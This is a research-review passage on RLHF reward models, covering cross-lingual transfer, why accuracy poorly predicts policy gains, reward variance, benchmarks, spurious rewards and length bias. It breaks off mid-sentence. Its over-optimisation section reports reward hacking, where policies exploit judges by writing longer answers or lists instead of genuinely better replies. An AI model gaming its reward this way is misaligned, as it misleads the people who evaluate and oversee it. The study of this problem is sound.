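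The reward model must also get the differences right on answers unlike those in its labelled pairs, which is harder. Doing so could explain why a policy improves, but it depends on generalising to new answers, languages and subjects, and switching from pairwise comparisons to single scores doesn't improve that. PaTaRM and IRPM reduce the resources needed to use generative judgement in training, and sometimes make it more accurate, but neither adds information about absolute quality that comparisons lack.

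The change from pairwise comparisons to single scores helps explain certain failures. A reward model can improve a policy in every language and still be unfit to filter answers using the same cut-off score for every language. High pairwise accuracy within each language would not rule this out or show what happens when a policy can mix languages.

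## How far a reward model's accuracy accounts for the improvement

Wu and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy at judging answers in a new language was a poor predictor of how much it would improve a policy in that language. This was unexpected, since a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt more accurately ought to improve the policy more.

### Accuracy in the 2024 experiments

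Wu and colleagues applied each summarisation reward model to labelled summaries in all six languages and counted how often it correctly classified a summary as good or bad. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, with the language of the training labels in rows and the language of the summaries in columns. The last row gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
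|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| English | 62.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| Spanish | 67.4 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Russian | 66.5 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 66.8 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 63.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| Majority guess | 52.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 67.9 |

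The reward models beat the majority guess by modest margins in 27 of the 30 cross-language combinations, and the three exceptions all involved Vietnamese summaries. Accuracy averaged 66.7% in a new language and 70.2% in the language of their training labels, yet reward models trained in the target language had no advantage in win rate.

In dialogue, the reward models had to pick the better of two replies. Wu and colleagues compared them with a rule based only on length, which always picks the longer reply or always the shorter one, depending on which did better on the training data. This rule was right for 66.1% of English pairs, 68.1% of Spanish pairs and 71.1% of Russian pairs. The reward models did worse than the rule in five of nine combinations, including all three that used the Russian reward model. They agreed with the rule on 72.6% of pairs, whereas unrelated judges of the same accuracy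 would agree on 56.6%. Length therefore predicts many, but far from all, of their choices.

These accuracies look less weak given how unreliable the labels are. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed with each other 63% and 66% of the time on similar dialogue data. The English reward model matched 68.4% of the English dialogue labels, and PaLM-2-L, a far larger model, matched 72.0%.

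In a further test that didn't need labels, Wu and colleagues took answers from policies that had already been improved with a native reward model and checked whether foreign reward models scored them above answers from the SFT model. Most did, and the gap in scores grew during reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reward models trained in different languages give high scores to similar answers, but weaker evidence that those scores reflect quality, because the result would be the same if the models all gave longer answers higher scores.

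Accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model helped most. The Turkish reward model was the most accurate, in its own language and on average across all six languages, but came third in best-of-64 win rate. The English one had the highest win rate but was fifth in accuracy. The Vietnamese one was only 3.4 points more accurate in its own language than always guessing the majority label. Yet when people judged the reinforcement-learning policies, the English policy trained with it had a win rate of 66.2%, the highest of the six.

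Wu and colleagues ranked the reward models for each target language by accuracy and again by win rate. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages zero for unrelated ones. On summaries, it averaged 0.1 for both best-of-64 and reinforcement learning.

Nothing else they tried predicted success either. The Russian reward model overfitted least, judging by the gap between its training and validation losses, but it was the worst source for best-of-64. Russian also has the second-largest share of mT5's pretraining text among the six languages, so the amount of pretraining text doesn't explain the ranking. The amounts of SFT and reward data don't explain it either, and neither do the grammatical and phonological features discussed earlier.

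### What a tau of 0.1 leaves open

With six reward models and no real association, tau for one target language has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging over six independent targets would reduce this to 0.14, so a moderate association, with a true tau of perhaps 0.3, would be hard to rule out. The actual uncertainty is larger because the targets share the same six reward models, which rank much the same way in each language. Ranking only the five foreign reward models for each target gives an average tau of 0.05 for best-of-64, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 if the targets were independent.

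The accuracies are also so close together that much of the reward models' ranking could be due to chance. Each accuracy is based on 1,096 to 2,071 summaries, so its margin of error is two to three points either way. On Russian summaries, all six reward models are within four points of one another.

Across the six source languages, the correlation between a reward model's average accuracy and its average best-of-64 win rate is 0.41. Without the English reward model, it is 0.90. Dropping a model because it doesn't fit would be a bad way to establish a link, but a conclusion that depends this heavily on one model is not secure.

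The English reward model may also have been better at ranking summaries than its accuracy suggests. On German summaries, it had the lowest accuracy of the six but the highest win rate. It would explain this if the model scored all German summaries somewhat too high, since that would lower its accuracy without changing the ranking. Good labels are much more common in some languages than in others, and a native reward model, which is trained on labels in the target language, can learn how common they are. This helps it classify summaries but not choose between them.

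The dialogue results support this explanation, since accuracy there already measures the ability to choose between two answers to the same prompt. With PaLM-2-L as judge, accuracy and best-of-64 win rate rank the dialogue reward models in the same order in eight of nine comparisons, a much closer match than on summaries. However, there were only three reward models, and the Russian one had so few labels that any sensible measure would probably have ranked it last.

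### How a weak judge can help

A reward model that is right only 60% of the time sounds nearly useless, but best-of-64 gives it many chances to find a good answer. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't use anyone's data. Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt and the scores they receive follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

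$$P=\tfrac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

so a pairwise accuracy of 60% means a correlation of sin(0.1π), or about 0.31. The highest of 64 scores is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The quality of the chosen answer is therefore on average 0.31 × 2.34 = 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, and the answer beats a fresh one from the same policy with probability

$$P_{\text{win}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.34\,\rho}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.52)\approx 0.70,$$

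where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choosing from four answers would give 59%, and choosing from 16 would give 65%.

This assumes that the final judge always recognises the better answer. The last column below instead assumes a judge who picks the better answer in 70% of random pairs and whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's.

| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | Correlation with quality | Best-of-64 win rate, perfect judge | Best-of-64 win rate, 70% judge |
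|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 60% | 56% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 70% | 62% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 78% | 67% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 85% | 72% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 94% | 80% |

Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 win rate on summaries averaged 58.8%, an improvement that reward models with low accuracy could have produced. In dialogue, the English reward model's accuracy of 68.4% would give a win rate of about 71% with the less reliable judge. The measured rate for English was 62.9% with PaLM-2-L as judge. It might be lower partly because the 64 answers come from one policy, so they are more alike and harder to tell apart than the labelled replies, which different people wrote.

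The calculation also assumes that the reward model is as reliable about its highest-scoring answers as about ordinary ones. In practice, unusually high scores are often wrong.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the distances between them matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a quantity they call reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers a policy actually gives:

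$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where *r̄*(*x*) is the policy's average score on the prompt.

The simplest kind of policy has a separate adjustable number θ_y for every possible answer, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the average score is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big).$$

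Training pushes up answers that score above the policy's average and pushes down those below it. Because no probability exceeds one, the squared length of the gradient is at most *V*(*x*), the variance of the scores. If the policy's likely answers all score nearly the same, the gradient is tiny, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

In the bridge closure example, the policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the right order is A, C, B. A reward model that scores them 0.02, 0 and 0.01 is perfectly accurate. The half-trained model scored them 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with B and C the wrong way round, but its first update pushes the policy towards A by 0.33, compared with 0.0026 for the accurate model.

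Multiplying the accurate scores by 100 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem remains when a reward model scores sensible answers very differently from nonsense but gives nearly the same score to all the sensible answers the policy writes. Some algorithms reduce this problem, such as GRPO, which usually divides by the spread of the sampled scores.

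Razin and colleagues' main theorem applies to language models in general. Under the theorem, raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the variance averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. This holds whether reward is measured by the reward model or by true quality. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the initial gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly. The second part is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

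Two further theorems concern the simple policies with one number per answer. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, which does no harm once the policy has learned to give that answer. Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. If one reward model separates only answer A from the rest and another separates only answer B, a policy that never writes B can learn only from the first. The theorems prove that such reward models exist but do not show how common they are.

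Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They used ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled much of Hong and colleagues' data, as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models that differed in how many training prompts came with the policy's own answers and how many with UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table gives each reward model's variance and its pairwise accuracy (%) on answers from the policy and from UltraFeedback.

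| | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

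These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five ordinary models in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. They are still a good reason to distrust accuracy measured on other models' answers, because that accuracy was highest for the one with the lowest variance.

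A second experiment used four public reward models that scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench. Different reward models raised true quality the most for different policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training raised its scores more than those of the other reward models, but didn't produce the largest gain in true quality. High variance makes a policy learn quickly whether or not the reward model is accurate.

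Wu and colleagues didn't report reward variance, but they measured how far each policy moved from its SFT model. They plotted this KL divergence against PaLM-2-L's win rates for all the summarisation policies and saw no clear relationship. GPT-4's win rates suggest there is one when policies are compared only within the same target language. Of 90 pairs of policies, the one that moved further had the higher win rate in 66 and the lower in 19, with ties in the rest, which gives a tau of about 0.5. The same reward models tended to move policies furthest in every language, so this is weaker evidence than 90 independent pairs would be. It still fits the idea that some reward models helped more because their scores pushed the policy harder.

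Son and colleagues found that good and bad answers get more similar scores in languages with little training text. The resulting low reward variance could also weaken transfer to those languages, because reinforcement learning could be slow even if the reward model still ranked most pairs correctly.

### Benchmark scores and later outcomes

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test often predicts its best-of-*n* performance well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench in which, for most questions, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 SFT, on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, the correlation between their benchmark scores and performance was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models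 with higher scores on its own test gave larger best-of-*n* gains in code and mathematics.

The choice of policy probably strengthened the link. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies but found that too many of the 16 answers these produced were already correct for it to matter much which one was picked. The link may also be weaker where people's tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-*n* results and 0.37 with PPO results, though two other personalised tests did worse. The coefficients are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.26 from zero.

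The results are different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with PPO 17 times, using a different reward model each time. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on their tests. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its figures are comparable only with one another.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
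| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but deliberately bad | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Accuracy matters at the low end. Random choice would score about 25%. A reward model that scored 22.1% left the policy's score almost unchanged at 54.2, and one that scored 6.1% reduced it to 38.0. Whether reinforcement learning improved this policy therefore depended on what the reward model preferred.

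Above about 50% accuracy, more accurate reward models brought no further gain. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark score correlates at 0.71 with best-of-16 performance and at −0.26 with performance after PPO. The PPO correlation means little, because the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Those results are also close to the 60.3 that a Tulu model reached with DPO on the same kind of preference data. The limit may therefore come from the policy, the prompts or the training method. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide differences in how easily training went wrong.

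The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers and among the worst for PPO. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, so a developer who chose the reward model at the top of the table would have gained almost nothing from PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores, and they conclude that a reward model should come from the same family as the policy. They don't establish why, but possible reasons include low reward variance on Tulu's answers and errors that only appear as the policy changes.

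Two earlier projects tested benchmarks more directly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, computed 12 measures of reward models across 12 domains, then trained policies with the reward models and had people compare the results on a crowdsourcing platform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) avoids the cost of human judges. It treats one reward model as the truth and trains a policy with another, then repeats this for every ordered pair. This shows exactly how much true reward a policy loses because of its reward model's errors, but the "truth" is still a reward model and may share mistakes with the others.

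### Over-optimisation

Training can raise the reward model's scores while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when they want to stress that the policy is exploiting a flaw. The best-known study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which used a large reward model in place of human judges to track true and measured reward separately.

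Errors that barely affect a reward model's pairwise accuracy can easily have a large effect when a policy is optimised against it. Suppose that a policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others, which score equally. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw has almost no effect on accuracy. Best-of-64 sampling would return the bad answer for about 6% of prompts, and the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1 would give it about 96% of the time.

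Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The average score over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B, while the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

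To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the judges gave. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A judge may choose that reply because it contains a bulleted list, and a policy trained with that judge can then learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies. Using Gemini-3-Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons, they found that RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

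They then compared seven reward models. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also requires sound reasons, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the printed results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy therefore predicted final performance fairly well among reward models that the policy didn't exploit, but it failed to predict the collapse.

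The stricter score also has weaknesses. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the answers against them, so the score partly measures how closely a judge reasons like Gemini. Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in the ordinary way, rewarding it for correct choices regardless of its reasons. This lowered its stricter score on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly better than before. When they rewarded the judge only for correct choices with sound reasons, the policy reached 61.7.

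Larger reward models seem harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to get higher scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, its answer length stayed much more stable, and it did better on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on that benchmark, and the paper describes vulnerability to exploitation as the more decisive factor.

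Accuracy may matter more in long training runs than in short ones. Razin and colleagues found that when they kept training on an imperfect reward model, true quality eventually levelled off and could then fall. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause this. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality while moving less far from the SFT model.

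Wu and colleagues saw no over-optimisation, but they gave it little time to develop. During reinforcement learning, the policy didn't start to change until step 2,000, which left 1,000 steps of training for summaries and 500 for dialogue. A longer run might have shown a difference between the accurate reward models and the others, or shown which ones a policy could exploit in a language without labels.

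## Other explanations of why RLHF works

When a policy's win rate rises in a new language, the reward model may have contributed little. The policy might have improved under almost any reward, or the judge might make the same mistakes as the reward model. If either explanation accounted for the whole improvement, the reward model's generalisation would explain none of it. In other explanations, generalisation still plays a part. A reward model that simply favours long answers still applies a preference in the new language, although a crude one. And if judging answers is easier than writing them, that is a reason to expect a reward model to generalise well.

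### Abilities the policy already has

A pretrained model may be able to answer well, but not reliably. If so, training only has to make its better answers more frequent, and a reward that carries little information about quality might be enough. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of reinforcement learning to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

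The most striking evidence comes from mathematics, where the reward usually comes from a program that checks the answers, not from a reward model trained on preferences. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with much worse ones. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The table shows the gain after 300 steps.

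| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss ignores the answer entirely, so its effect is hard to explain. GRPO weights each update by the answer's advantage *A*, which is its reward compared with the average for its group. With coin tosses, *A* is independent of the answer and averages zero, so the average update is

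$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Individual updates still move the policy, but in random directions.

Shao and colleagues later proposed that clipping explains why training on spurious rewards favours behaviour that is already common. GRPO and PPO stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because a 20% increase would take its probability above one. Clipping therefore restricts increases in rare behaviour more than in common behaviour. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with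 code from 65% to over 90%.

Using code more often can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about eight points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The coin-toss reward added 21.4, so the model must also have become more accurate in at least one style.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that coin-toss training often improved the same model with clipping switched off. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Coin-toss training also improved a Llama model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. A weaker 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained much less.

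Chen and colleagues suggest that coin tosses do less damage to strong models. If *n* of *G* sampled answers are correct, they calculate how much of the push towards the correct answers is lost when coin tosses replace correct rewards. On average, the loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

This quantity is small when nearly every answer is correct, which helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but it is just as small when nearly every answer is wrong. It also always equals the whole push that correct rewards would have given, so the formula doesn't explain why a strong model improves.

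Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in its pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen gains to this, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. On AIME 2024, a competition exam that the models could have seen, coin-toss rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

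Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and training with coin-toss rewards added only 4.3. After OLMo-2's developers had briefly trained the model on more task-focused text, coin tosses added 26.8 points on average. But these gains were erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of that average, and coin tosses added more than ten points at only three of the twelve later checkpoints.

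Mao and colleagues also trained both versions of the model on the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The gain therefore depends partly on the model being trained, not only on the answers and rewards it receives. However, the 4.5-point average comes mostly from one of the 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

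Another test replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so in the successful runs the model must have learned something general about how to respond to such a request.

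These findings make it risky to credit a reward for an improvement in mathematics without also trying a random reward on the same policy. They don't explain Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 results. A random reward would pick one of the 64 answers at random, so the win rate would be 50%. Any reliable gain from best-of-64 requires a reward model whose scores carry some information about the judge's preferences.

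The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning, but Malik and colleagues' experiments come close to the right control. A reward model that scored about as well as chance left their policy almost unchanged, and a worse one damaged it. However, their policy was built on Llama, and Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards rarely help Llama models. The result might differ for Qwen policies, like those in the multilingual experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Anugraha and colleagues.

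Most reward models are more comparable to noisy rewards than to random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. On average, the rewards still pushed the policy in the right direction, but at a fifth of the normal strength. A Qwen2.5-7B policy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips, while a Llama policy collapsed when only 30% were flipped. A capable policy can evidently learn from a weak signal. This would help to explain why Wu and colleagues' improvements depended much more on the policy than on the reward model, but training still requires a source of signal.

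### Length and formatting

A reward model can favour long answers in any language without understanding the text. If labellers tend to choose the longer of two English replies, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour length and score longer Spanish replies higher too. A preference for headings, lists and bold type can carry over in the same way.

Some of RLHF's success may come from making answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that, in three settings, much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Training policies with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. The paper traced the bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

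Length could also account for much of the gain in Wu and colleagues' dialogue experiment. Their length rule was right on about two thirds of English pairs, nearly as many as the English reward model. Under the assumptions of the earlier best-of-64 calculation, a selector with that accuracy would have a win rate of about 68% with a judge who is right 70% of the time, which is higher than the English reward model's measured win rate with PaLM-2-L as judge. This doesn't show that length caused the gain, because length may predict quality less well among 64 answers from one policy.

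Researchers now often adjust win rates for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which models wrote the answers, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. It then estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Adjusting for length removed more than half of the average gain in Yang and colleagues' multilingual results.

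The adjusted figure may differ from the true improvement. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary step or a useful example, and the adjustment removes some of that benefit along with the judge's bias toward longer answers. It also doesn't correct for other surface features, such as formatting and tone, which could account for some of the remaining gain.

Experiments in mathematics provide some evidence about these other features. Shao and colleagues rewarded a model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right, and its score rose by 13.8 points. Some of this gain may have come from making answers easier for the checking program to find. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of a reward model that scores individual steps of a solution. After a policy was trained on those scores, rephrasing its answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that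 part of the gain depended on wording.

Better reward models seem to depend less on length. The Nemotron-Cascade policy was less prone to writing longer answers when its reward model was larger. Even Wu and colleagues' small dialogue reward models often gave different results from the length rule.

If surface features explain most of the improvement, the reward model has still generalised, but only narrowly. It would probably reward the same features on new subjects, whether or not they were useful there. Rewarding detail might help with travel advice but do nothing to distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one. This could produce transfer that is reliable between languages but not between tasks, much like the experimental results.

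### Changes that spread within the policy

A policy may improve in Spanish because training in English changed parameters it uses for both languages. In that case, the reward model never needs to score a Spanish answer.

In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train multilingual models on English comparisons between toxic and harmless text. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. They traced the effect to parts of the network that respond to similar content and influence the output in several languages. Toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model could more easily match with their English translations.

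DPO has no separate reward model, so a reward model's ability to judge other languages can't explain why DPO reduces toxicity across languages. The policy's own transfer across languages could explain much of RLHF's multilingual benefit in practice when most training prompts are in English. Reducing toxicity may be unusually easy, though, because the policy only has to avoid a kind of text it already represents similarly across languages. Making its answers more helpful may require more.

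Transfer within the policy can't explain Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 results, since best-of-64 leaves the policy unchanged. It doesn't explain their reinforcement-learning results either. They trained the policy on prompts in the target language, and a reward model trained on another language scored its answers in the target language. If those scores had been uninformative, there would have been no improvement in English to carry over to the target language.

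Yang and colleagues used an implicit reward, which measured how English training had changed the probabilities the model assigned to answers in other languages. Transfer within the policy and transfer of the reward are therefore the same change measured in two ways.

A reward model that is separate from the policy may transfer across languages by a similar mechanism, in which English labels change its scores for Turkish answers through parameters that serve both languages. If a policy's Turkish answers change after English training, it is therefore more plausible that a reward model's Turkish scores would too. To tell whether the policy or the reward model produced an improvement, one has to know which languages each was trained in.

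### Judging may be simpler than writing

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a few minutes, but solving it can take an hour. If a similar gap exists for summaries or chat, a reward model could learn what people prefer from fewer examples than a policy would need to learn to produce it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why training a reward model first often works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. The advantage is surprising because the reward model can only pass on or lose information from the human labels.

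In an idealised case, they prove that the extra stage makes no difference. Suppose that training maximises the average reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy's answers varied. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers to the same prompt, *Z*(*x*) cancels:

$$\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi^*(y_l\mid x)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

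If we treat the policy's log-probabilities as scores, the policy fits every pairwise label exactly as well as the reward model does. So if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences, and training finds the best fit for each, training directly on the labels produces the same policy as training with the reward model.

The experiments gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using DPO for both methods so that they weren't also comparing algorithms. The direct method trained the policy on the human comparisons. The two-stage method trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the policy's own answers to each prompt, and trained the policy on the best and worst of them. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, regardless of how much of the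 preference data they used. The two-stage method also improved policies that had already been trained directly on the human comparisons.

They considered five explanations before settling on their own.

| Possible reason for the advantage | Evidence against it as the whole explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | The reward model's labels for them contain no new human judgements |
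| Direct training fails to keep the policy close to its starting point | Both methods used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| The two-stage method makes optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of training prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still helped when all the comparisons came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones |

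The last row does not count against generalisation. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out comparisons, and more accurate reward models did better in best-of-*n*. Swamy and colleagues accept that reward models generalise better, but object that this leaves the reason for the difference unexplained.

Their own explanation is that a network needs fewer examples to learn simple functions, and the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. Starting with a reward model restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all the policies the network can represent. With unlimited labels, this advantage should disappear.

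Two experiments were designed to remove the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. One used two-word summaries, which should have been about as easy to write as to judge, and the second stage added at most about one percentage point. The other replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. Anyone who knew the reference well enough to calculate the score could also copy the reference, so judging should have been no easier than writing. The second stage brought no improvement there.

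Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. Twenty-five two-word summaries may be too similar for a reward model to find a much better one. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a reference it couldn't see, so it may have been inaccurate. Another round of direct training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit. Comparing reward models of different sizes gives more direct evidence. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected answers almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear benefit.

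Razin and colleagues object to using this idea to explain why implicit reward models are less accurate. According to that argument, an implicit model has to learn to write correct answers because its score comes from their probability. But the score depends on how much training has changed the probability, and a very improbable answer can become far more probable without becoming common. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of no more than

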